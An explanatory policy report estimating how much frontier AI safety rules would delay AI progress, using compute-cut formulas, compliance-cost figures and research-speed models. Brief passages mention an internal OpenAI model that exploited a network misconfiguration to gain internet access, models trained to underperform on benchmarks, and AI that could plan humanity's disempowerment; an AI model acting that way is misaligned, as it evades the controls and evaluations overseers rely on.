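# Estimating how much safety regulation would slow frontier AI development

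## What a slowdown estimate measures

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Few organisations do this work. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten firms in the United States and puts the cost of producing such systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Lawmakers have proposed safety rules for these firms and have passed them in a few places. A safety rule is a legal requirement meant to reduce serious harm from frontier AI, such as a large cyberattack or help with building a biological weapon.

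A slowdown estimate measures delay, meaning how many days, months or years later a given capability arrives because of a rule. People disagree about how long that delay would be. Some critics expect safety regulation to cripple AI development, some supporters think developers would hardly notice it, and others support certain rules because they would slow development. An estimate has to start from a particular rule, since "regulation" covers anything from a filing duty to a ban.

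### Kinds of safety rule

The lightest rules require developers to disclose what they are doing and to test their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly requires disclosure. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. None of these duties requires a developer to wait for official approval.

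The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is a current example of an approval rule. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and model review processes in place, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies would then need authorisation to develop qualifying models and a further approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill was still in committee in early November 2026.

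A third class of rule limits the inputs to research, above all computing power ("compute"). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Raising the customer share to 100% would turn the rule into a pause. Another option restricts research tools instead of compute, letting developers use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The group calls these measures "pacing", which means deliberately controlling when models above a given capability level are developed.

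Input limits can also be conditional. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would first specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. The policy would push compute and talent towards other work only if developers crossed a threshold. Such a rule causes no delay if nobody crosses a threshold, so a single estimate of the delay is an average over quite different cases.

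### From the rule to the date

Every estimate has to cover the same chain of causes. The rule changes a developer's costs, its waiting times or the inputs it may use. As a result, the developer does fewer experiments and smaller training runs, and its engineers spend time writing reports instead of code. This changes when a capability arrives.

The chain can break at any link, and it breaks at the first if the rule does not cover the model that matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released that month that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

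Knowing how much a regulation costs a developer is not enough to work out how long it delays development. A developer that pays its auditors out of money it would otherwise have kept as profit runs the same experiments as before, with no delay. But a one-month wait for a signature may cost almost nothing in fees and still hold up a training run for a month.

A rule can delay a model's release without delaying development, because developers use their models internally, including to build the next model, before they sell access to them. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months, and a mandatory review takes three. If the review delays only the public release, every model reaches customers three months late and the lag never grows. (Lost sales might eventually mean fewer chips, but that is a second-order effect.) If the developer must also wait for the review before using the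 model to build a successor, and can do nothing useful in the meantime, each cycle takes nine months, and four cycles take three years instead of two. The slowdown factor, which is how many times longer it takes to get from one capability level to another under the rule than without it, is then 1.5. Real developers would find something useful to do while they waited, so 1.5 is an upper bound for this example.

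Current proposals include both kinds of delay. The Sanders and Casar bill would require approval to deploy a model, which on its own would delay release, and authorisation to develop one, which would affect the research itself. The recommendations that California's governor published in November 2026 would require independent testing through training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They have no legal force until the legislature acts, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses proposals that would make developers evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, and others that would require three to nine months of public deployment first. He finds the evaluations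 more practical, since public use may reveal little about the danger of giving a model access to a laboratory's research tools. Both requirements would put the wait inside the development cycle, where delays can accumulate.

### Measures of pace

Estimating how much later a capability would arrive requires a measure of capability. One common measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed for software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports METR's finding that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a developer whose best model has half the horizon it would otherwise have had is seven months behind.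 If the doubling time were four months, the same gap would be a four-month delay. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so models reach a given task length later at the stricter standard.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, computed by the research organisation Epoch AI, is broader because it combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, into a single score per model. AI Futures Project suggests that a regulator could track a score of this kind and tighten or loosen the compute minimums as it changes, ideally including some private benchmarks to make the score harder for companies to game. Companies might, for instance, train a model to underperform on the tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this. Dividing a gap in index points by the number of points the frontier gains in a year gives the delay in years.

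The remaining option is to name a milestone and give its date. AI Futures Project does this in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The ten-year delay is a premise of the plan it recommends, not a measurement of what a rule would do. Milestones describe what people care about, but they can be hard to define. Sanders and Casar, for instance, count a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. Those two conditions could be met years apart, and a rule could delay one more than the other.

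### The path without the rule

A delay is the difference between how development proceeds under a rule and how it would have proceeded without it. The second path, the counterfactual, never happens, so it has to be assumed. Much of the disagreement between estimates can come from different assumptions about the counterfactual without this being obvious.

Whitfill and colleagues study money and chips rather than regulation, but their projections illustrate how a slowdown estimate depends on the baseline. They compare a path on which OpenAI's compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate with one that follows the company's own spending projections, on which growth slows from about 2028. Models can do month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2029 on the first path and in 2033 on the second. If a law capped OpenAI's compute at the level the company already projects, an analyst using the historical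 trend as the baseline could attribute a four-year delay to the law, while one using the company's projections would find no delay.

The same problem arises with precautions that companies take anyway. Lorica recounts that OpenAI paused some training in September 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, after an internal model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. A rule requiring the same pause in the same weeks would have added no delay. The counterfactual should also include existing law. Tam's *United States* lists a California disclosure law that has applied since January 2026, annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028, and the New York act. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, and the new version would override only those state laws that are less strict, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November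 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Such a bill would slow developers only to the extent that it adds to the duties they would have under state law anyway.

### One-off cuts and slower growth

For input limits there is a simple way to turn a loss of compute into a delay. It concerns research compute, the computing power a developer spends on experiments, automated research and training, as opposed to serving customers. Suppose research compute grows exponentially at a continuous rate g, and from some date onward a rule takes away a fixed share d of it. The developer keeps the fraction 1 − d, and that remainder goes on growing at the old rate. It returns to its former level once it has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − d), which takes

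delay = ln(1/(1 − d)) / g

years. The same gap separates the two paths at every later level of compute, so the whole path shifts to the right by a fixed amount. If compute grows fivefold a year, g is ln 5, or about 1.61. Losing half the compute then costs 0.69/1.61 = 0.43 years, which is about five months.

Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from 2024 that the training compute of frontier models grows four to five times a year. If research compute as a whole grows at that pace, the formula gives these delays:

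| Share of research compute lost | Delay at fourfold growth | Delay at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 28 days | 24 days |
| 25% | 2.5 months | 2.1 months |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 90% | 20 months | 17 months |

Small losses of compute cause very short delays, because a fast-growing stock of chips soon makes up for them. The delays would be longer if compute grew slowly. If it doubled every year, for example, losing half of it would cause a one-year delay.

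The AI Futures Project minimums leave 5% of a company's total compute for capability research, but d is not 95%, because it is the share of research compute lost. If the company previously spent half its compute on such research, it loses 90% of that, and the delay at fivefold growth is 17 months. If it previously spent a quarter, it loses 80%, and the delay is exactly one year. For a full pause, d equals 1 and the formula gives an infinite delay, which is right only if the pause never ends. For a temporary pause, the natural first guess is the length of the pause, minus the time saved by work developers can still do during it. For example, the AI Futures Project mentions that companies might generate training data in advance and that their engineers would go on making models cheaper to run.

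Unlike a cut in the level of compute, a cut in its growth rate causes a delay that increases the further ahead one looks. If a rule lowers growth from g to a smaller rate h, a level of compute that was T years away is now T × g/h years away, so the delay is T × (g/h − 1). Halving the growth rate (from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold, the square root of five) makes the delay equal to T, so a milestone one year away arrives in two years and one four years away arrives in eight. At fivefold growth, halving the level of compute and halving its growth rate delay a milestone about five months away by the same amount. For later milestones, the growth cut causes the longer delay.

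Whitfill and colleagues derive the matching result for capability. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. In their OpenAI projection, the delay grows from about two years for week-long tasks at 50% reliability to four years for month-long tasks, and to seven years for month-long tasks at 80%. So when a rule affects growth, an estimate such as "the rule delays AI by two years" is incomplete unless it specifies the capability being delayed.

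All this arithmetic assumes that capability tracks compute, so that a developer five months behind in compute is also five months behind in what its models can do. The strength of that link can be expressed as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in the other. Using two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that one percent more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.454% when training methods stay the same, so doubling compute would lengthen it by about 37%. They do not consider evidence from two families decisive. The delay formula does not include this elasticity, because a fixed cut in compute sets the developer back by the same amount of time whether capability rises steeply or slowly with compute. But the formula does assume that training methods are set back by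 as much time as compute, and they may not be, since better algorithms also come from people and ideas.

How far anyone can trust a delay estimate depends on what analysts know about its inputs. Analysts face risk when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, uncertainty when they know the outcomes but not the probabilities, and deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Next year's growth in compute is somewhere between risk and uncertainty, because analysts can extrapolate from years of records. The value of five months of a capability that does not exist yet is deeply uncertain, so analysts need methods that can compare rules without an agreed forecast.

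## Adding up the cost of compliance

The most direct way to estimate a slowdown is to add up what it costs to comply with the rule. The analyst lists the duties the rule adds to what developers already do, then estimates the cost of the staff hours, outside fees and computing time each one takes. For the RAISE Act, the list would include writing transparency reports, keeping people ready to report an incident within 72 hours and summarising the risks from internal use. Dividing the total by the cost of developing a model gives a percentage, which the conversion formula turns into days. Waiting time should also be counted, but it is harder to price because developers aren't billed for it.

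### Alexander's one percent

The blogger Scott Alexander made a short calculation of this kind in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025). It covered SB 53 (the California disclosure law), the RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. As he summarises them, these would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out what their models may and may not do. Developers would also have to protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks, and tell the government about any that can.

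Testing is the only duty whose cost he estimates. METR and another nonprofit, Apollo Research, already run similar tests on public models, and he guesses that their budgets are $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits, so he raises the $20 million total to $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. Testing would therefore add 0.1% to the cost at the low end of that range and about 0.03% at the high end.

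Alexander then asked some AI company employees whether this seemed right. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He expected the next round of rules to require outside audits and location checks on chips, and added perhaps another 1% for those, though he admitted he did not know the details.

If the developer's budget is fixed, a 2% rise in costs means about 2% less compute. The resulting delay does not depend much on how fast compute grows. The conversion formula gives 4.5 days if compute grows fivefold a year and 5.2 days if it grows fourfold. Alexander's rule of thumb, that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years, gives three to six days.

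The estimate depends on the 2% figure, which is uncertain. The budgets are guesses, the tenfold increase comes from a few unnamed people, and Alexander chose the second 1% without a calculation. He considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and there were ten such rules. One rule that raised costs by 10% would cause a delay of about three and a half weeks. Ten of them would double the cost of a training run and cause a delay of five to six months, and he accepts that a burden of that size could matter in a close race.

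The percentage also depends on the size of the developer. Alexander's 1% of a $25 billion training run is $250 million. If a developer that spends $1 billion a year had to spend the same $250 million on compliance, its costs would rise by 25% and it would fall seven or eight weeks behind. A smaller company would presumably spend less on coordination because it has fewer people, but the tests cost about the same for any developer.

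### Anthropic's accounts

Since Alexander wrote, Anthropic has published figures that can replace his guess about the cost of development. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October to register its planned sale of shares, reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. Some of that internal use is probably not research.

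Doubling the half-year figure gives about $11.9 billion a year, less than half of what Alexander assumed for a single training run. His $250 million compliance cost would be 2.1% of that annual spending. Adding another $250 million for later rules would raise the burden to 4.2%, and the delay would be nine to eleven days instead of four or five. But spending in the same half of 2025 was only $1.20 billion, so it grew almost fivefold in a year. If it grew that much again and compliance costs stayed the same, the burden would fall from 4.2% to below 1%.

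The choice of denominator matters about as much as the choice of year. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, out of total operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Alexander's $250 million would have been 3.4% of compute spending and 2.0% of total expenses. Total expenses include sales and marketing, which have little to do with the pace of research, while compute spending leaves out researchers' salaries.

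The money for compliance would also probably not come out of research. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. It could pay its auditors out of that cash. Computing capacity is harder to add, since Tom's Hardware notes that the company buys it 12 to 18 months ahead and describes itself as short of compute for its customers. Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of compute, so every test on its own chips displaces either research or paying customers. For a company like this, it would be better to measure the cost of compliance in hours of chip time and researchers' time than in dollars.

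### The billion-dollar evaluators

According to Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Accenture's press release gives the same sum but describes the purpose more broadly, as AI safety. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* instead reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate Anthropic, which would raise the price of outside testing a good deal if it were right.

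Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, but Anthropic also plans to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture will work for other developers. The $1 billion is therefore planned spending across a whole field of work rather than the price of a single contract.

Anthropic's share comes to $200 million a year, eight times what Alexander allowed for testing. That is 1.7% of the $11.9 billion, or about four days of delay if all of it came out of research compute. The money also pays for much more than the tests in the 2025 bills, since the evaluators are to monitor models during training and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic chose to do this without a law, so requiring it would add little to Anthropic's costs, though it might add a lot to those of a competitor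 with no such plan.

### Official hours and simulated hours

Government agencies usually estimate the cost of compliance from the hours of work a rule requires. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) collects official estimates for three American rules that touch on AI. Two are California privacy rules, one requiring businesses to assess the risks of how they process personal data and the other requiring them to tell consumers about automated decisions and let them opt out. Economists commissioned by California talked to people in industry and estimated that a business's first risk assessment would take 120 hours, or $6,768 at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour.

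The third rule concerns frontier AI much more directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed that companies with very large models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. BIS estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total across at most 15 companies, which Rinehart converts to 333 hours each. Three industry groups objected that 5,000 hours was far too low.

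Rinehart suspected that the official figures were generally too low. As an alternative, he told three language models to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and asked each how many hours the work would take.

| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
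| BIS quarterly reports | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

He concludes that officials systematically underestimate the burden. The first-year figures only partly support this. Claude and Grok gave higher numbers than the officials for all three rules, but ChatGPT's range for risk assessments includes the official figure, and its estimate for the BIS reports is lower than the official one. The evidence is stronger for later years of the risk assessments, where the official figure is 18 to 36 hours and even ChatGPT's lowest answer is 40.

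The larger problem is that nobody compared the answers with hours logged by a real company. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about compliance, including complaints from business groups and advertisements from consultants, but they have never done the work, such as finding out which team holds the data. Agreement between two models is also weak evidence, because they were trained on much of the same text. Rinehart took the idea from a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. They gave the models long interviews with those people and measured how well the simulated answers matched the real ones. Rinehart's simulated compliance officers were not based on interviews, and he had no real answers to compare with theirs. He calls all of the estimates "heroic" and offers the simulated ones as a gut check.

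Official estimates do not have a good record either. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork burden. Rinehart reports that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on their analysts' personal judgement. The hours per company implied by the BIS figure also depend heavily on how many companies have to report. If the 5,000 hours were right but only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours, close to Claude's answer.

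Rinehart's estimates of hours are more useful than his ten-year cost totals. Using the official numbers, he puts the cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years. But the official numbers he quotes are $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, which add up to less than $0.8 billion even before discounting.

These disagreements make little difference to a frontier developer. Claude's 1,140 hours is a little over half of one employee's working year, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's staff at about 5,300. The highest dollar figure Rinehart found for the BIS rule came from the head of a payments company, who thought it could cost a business up to $815,500 a year. Taking that amount out of Anthropic's spending on research compute would set the company back by less than half an hour.

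The total cost of the Californian rules is large because they could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, nearly all of which use AI or personal data but don't develop frontier models. A law can therefore cost the economy billions without slowing frontier development. Alexander similarly leaves out rules such as Colorado's AI Act, which covers schools, hospitals and employers that use AI to make decisions, because the cost of such rules falls on AI users and is hard to express in compute.

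### Friction inside the company

Rohit Krishnan's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published in Strange Loop Canon, makes the main objection to Alexander's estimate, that a budget share is the wrong thing to measure. Dividing the cost of testing by the cost of training works only if the testers can do their job without affecting anyone else's, and Krishnan thinks no organisation runs that way. New approvals and reporting lines create what he calls coordination friction, so everyone gets through fewer rounds of work in a given time.

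His example is Facebook, whose legal department he puts at about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%. He believes the strain on the business is far greater than 2.5% of its output, though he grants that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth it. He adds that the very young researchers whom AI companies compete to hire may not want to work somewhere with more compliance. He also says rules tend to accumulate once there is a system to enforce them, as they did in finance after 2008.

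Alexander replied in the comments under Krishnan's post that the monetary cost alone was 0.1% to 0.2%. He had multiplied it by ten because people at the companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, personnel and delay. He argued that coordination friction was another name for that burden, so raising the estimate again would count it twice. Krishnan responded that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while Krishnan saw it as a structural limit on speed, which need not be proportional to the cost. He accepted 1% to 2% as a reasonable insider's view of the cost itself.

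Both of them can be right about the 2% and still expect very different delays. A tax causes a single delay of a few days, while a limit on velocity lengthens every round of research, so the delay keeps growing. If each round takes 2% longer, a capability four years away arrives 29 days late. If each takes 10% longer, it arrives almost five months late. Compliance can cause a 10% slowdown without costing much. Suppose a team changes its training methods every 20 working days and each change waits two days for a signature. The person who signs might cost well under 1% of the budget, but the team completes ten rounds in the time that eleven used to take.

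So Alexander's answer holds only if the people he asked had this kind of delay in mind and estimated its cost correctly. They gave him a percentage of training costs, and someone asked for that may well think of salaries and idle chips before lost months. Krishnan's evidence is no better. He doesn't measure the strain at Facebook, and when a reader questioned his figure of 2,000 lawyers, he said he had pieced it together from an older count of about 500 attorneys and that it probably included other staff. Another commenter doubted his point about hiring, because current compliance work on frontier models is largely designing and running tests, which researchers are generally happy to do.

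Time records from inside the companies could settle much of this. The most useful would show how long researchers wait between proposing an experiment and starting it, broken down into waits for chips, colleagues and approval. If a new rule added the kind of friction Krishnan describes, waits for approval would get longer when it took effect and each researcher would run fewer experiments, even though the compliance budget stayed small. If Alexander is right, the change would be too small to detect. Records of the share of researchers' hours spent on compliance, and of why job candidates turned down offers, would also help.

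The RAISE Act offers a reasonable opportunity to measure how much compliance slows developers, because some of its duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million, and companies still have a few weeks to record how they work before it takes effect. Comparing developers above and below that threshold would give only a rough estimate, because few firms do this work, the two groups differ in many other ways, and AI tools are changing the speed of research from month to month. Companies have little reason to publish such records, but embedded evaluators, who can follow how a company makes its decisions and talk to its staff, might be able to collect them.

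### A cost and a wait

A legal waiting period is the clearest example of a burden that a budget does not capture. For the same developer with a six-month cycle, the table compares a 30-day government review that costs nothing with a 2% burden, still assuming that staff can do nothing useful while they wait.

| Burden | Capability 1 year away | 2 years away | 4 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% higher cost | 4–5 days late | 4–5 days late | 4–5 days late |
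| Every round of research takes 2% longer | 7 days late | 15 days late | 29 days late |
| 30-day review that blocks release only | no delay in development | no delay in development | no delay in development |
| 30-day review that blocks the next training run | 60 days late | 120 days late | 240 days late |

A single 30-day wait delays development as much as a 12% to 14% rise in costs would, and the wait recurs with every model. Over four years, the review that blocks training causes roughly fifty times as much delay as the 2% cost. An analyst who added up only fees and salaries would rank the 2% cost as the greater delay, because the review is free.

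Including the cost of idle chips does not fully fix the method, because a rule can delay research without losing the company money. At Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, 30 days of research compute cost about $1 billion, forty times Alexander's figure for testing. But Anthropic has more demand from customers than it can serve, so during a review it could use its research chips to serve them. It might even earn more than in a normal month, although its next model would be delayed by 30 days.

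The 240 days are an upper limit. If researchers could use half the waiting time productively, the delay would fall to 120 days. A regulator could also start the review during training, for example through embedded evaluators, and finish it soon after the run ended. A 30-day review could therefore delay development by anywhere from a few days to eight months over the four years, depending on what the review blocks and how much research can continue without the blocked model.

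## Models of research speed when compute is restricted

A mandatory review stops some research for a known number of days, whereas a limit on compute lets research continue with fewer experiments and smaller training runs. Estimating the delay from a compute limit therefore requires a model of how compute leads to better methods. Instead of modelling this, the conversion formula assumes that methods fall behind by as much time as compute does. That assumption works for a one-off cut after which compute grows at its old rate, but not for a rule that stops compute from growing, because researchers with a fixed number of chips still find improvements.

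### The idea-production equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version that Whitfill and colleagues apply to AI, it is

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^b

A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling A halves the training compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. E is experimental compute, the computing power used to test new methods, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

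The exponent λ describes the return to running more experiments at once. Doubling compute doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because experiments run side by side partly duplicate each other. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If b is 0, ideas never get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate from the same experiments.

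Efficiency has grown fast so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on its basic text-prediction task fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. It also lists estimates of yearly efficiency gains, which are threefold for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole training process.

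Suppose efficiency is growing 3.5-fold a year, b is 1, and a rule freezes experimental compute. Efficiency then rises 2.25-fold in the first year instead of 3.5-fold, and sixfold over four years instead of 150-fold. It never stops improving, but its growth rate keeps falling. Cunningham and colleagues report the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

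For efficiency to grow at a constant rate, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^b. This gives a simple long-run rule:

growth rate of A = (λ/b) × growth rate of E

### Halving the growth of compute

Whitfill and colleagues combine this rule with an assumption about the time horizon, that it depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Let γ be the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute when methods stay the same. The horizon then grows at γ times the sum of two growth rates, that of training compute and that of efficiency. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the long-run rule turns this into

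growth rate of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/b) × g

Halving g therefore halves the growth of the horizon if γ and λ/b stay the same. The paper infers that γ has been constant because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. It estimates γ at 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/b at OpenAI, which together imply that the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. That fits OpenAI's history, in which the two grew at nearly the same rate.

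If γ is constant, small and large models trained with the same methods should fall on one straight line on a plot of log horizon against log training compute. The paper tests this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but hardly at all in training methods. It estimates most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, it also reports direct runs of METR's tasks, though these were done with less care than METR usually takes.

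A single slope for all 30 data points explained most of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size, and therefore training efficiency, differed between sizes. Counting only the compute that the most efficient training run would have needed for the same result raised the R² to 0.949.

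A slightly curved line fits even better, with an R² of 0.972. If the curve is real, each doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before, and slower compute growth causes longer delays. In the paper's OpenAI projection, the ability to complete week-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

The test covers only the half of the model that describes what extra training compute does when methods stay fixed. It provides no evidence about the other half, which describes how experiments lead to new methods. The authors acknowledge that other models would also pass the test. Their forecast of month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 is an illustration that depends on both halves of the model, on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, and on compute growth staying at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards.

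The basic model also leaves out researchers. An appendix adds them, assuming that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year regardless of compute. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth would leave about a tenth of the horizon's growth, all of it from hiring.

### The assumptions in 2026

The forecast is designed to hold even if the growth of compute changes, but it assumes that the relationship between compute and capability from 2019 to 2025 continues. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow even without regulation. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five, so each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds roughly a year between planning a project and using it. On this estimate,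 a trillion-dollar cluster that the trend predicted for around 2030 would arrive around 2035.

There is no sign yet of a slowdown in the growth of Anthropic's spending on research compute, which rose almost fivefold in the year to mid-2026. If growth does slow, a cap on compute growth will cause less delay, because compute would have grown slowly anyway, but a one-off cut will cause more. Losing 90% of research compute delays research by 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year, 23 months if it grows 3.3-fold (the recent pace for AI chips worldwide, according to Cunningham and colleagues), and 40 months if it only doubles.

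Developers now use some of their research compute to do researchers' work, a change that is harder to fit into the model. Whitfill and colleagues treat experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress and assume that training and experiments take fixed shares of total compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

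Any recent acceleration in AI progress is difficult to interpret. Suppose the time horizon started doubling every four months instead of seven while compute grew at its old rate. If this happened because each experiment had become more useful, halving compute growth would still halve the horizon's growth. If it happened because AI systems were doing research, halving compute growth might slow the horizon's growth by much less than half. The past ratio of the two growth rates doesn't show which explanation is right.

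The model also rules out self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems improve AI research enough for progress to speed up with no growth in chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that raising an AI system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point takes a gain in algorithmic efficiency of roughly 15%, and that, in the long run, 1% more research effort yields about 1% more efficiency. Acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each one-point gain made AI research more than 15% more productive, because each gain would bring the next one sooner.

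The paper estimates that each index point actually raises productivity by about 9%. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, whereas in early 2025 the benefit was not clearly above zero. About 16 index points separate the models of the two periods, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% a point. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only 4% a point.

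But the 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9%, because it relies on the estimate that efficiency triples each year. If we use the same paper's tenfold estimate and keep the authors' assumption that research effort triples each year, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI's heavy use of coding models suggests that effort has been growing faster. The authors conclude that progress is probably not self-sustaining currently but that the feedback is getting stronger. Excluding this feedback is therefore reasonable when estimating the next year's delay, but much less so when forecasting to 2033.

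### A tenfold cut

The AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI research, includes this feedback. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it models the automation of coding and then of "research taste", meaning skill in choosing and interpreting experiments. In most of its runs, most progress comes from software. The developers warn that only some of its parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

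A modified version of the model estimates that losing nine-tenths of its research compute would slow a company's progress by a factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. It compares two companies whose compute and staff are frozen when they reach some capability level. One keeps all its research compute, and the other keeps a tenth, divided among experiments, AI researchers and training in the same proportions as before. The slowdown factor, N, is the time the second company takes to reach the next level divided by the time the first takes.

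A short derivation gives nearly the same answer as the simulation. Let X be the effective compute of a company's best model, meaning the compute needed to train an equally good model at a fixed year's algorithmic efficiency. X increases each year by P × A, where P is that year's training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. The pace of progress is the growth rate of X, or P × A / X.

Cutting P tenfold makes progress ten times slower at first, but researchers keep improving their methods, so A grows faster than X and the pace recovers. The pace settles when X and A grow at the same rate, which the idea-production equation gives as research effort divided by A^b.

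Now compare the two companies when both have settled and have reached the same capability X. Let K be the factor by which compute fell, here 10, and r the factor by which research effort fell. The restricted company has K times less training compute and progresses N times more slowly. Since its pace is P × A / X, its algorithms must be K/N times as efficient as the other company's were at that capability. Better algorithms are harder to improve on, which slows research by a further factor of (K/N)^b. The total slowdown is therefore N = r × (K/N)^b, and solving for N gives

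N = (r × K^b)^(1/(1+b))

If ideas never got harder to find (b = 0), the slowdown, N, would equal the fall in research effort, r. If they got harder extremely fast, better software could not make up for lost hardware, and a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress by a factor approaching ten. In an intermediate case, where the same cut reduces research effort by a factor of 3.16 (the square root of ten) and b is 1, N is the square root of 31.6, or about 5.6.

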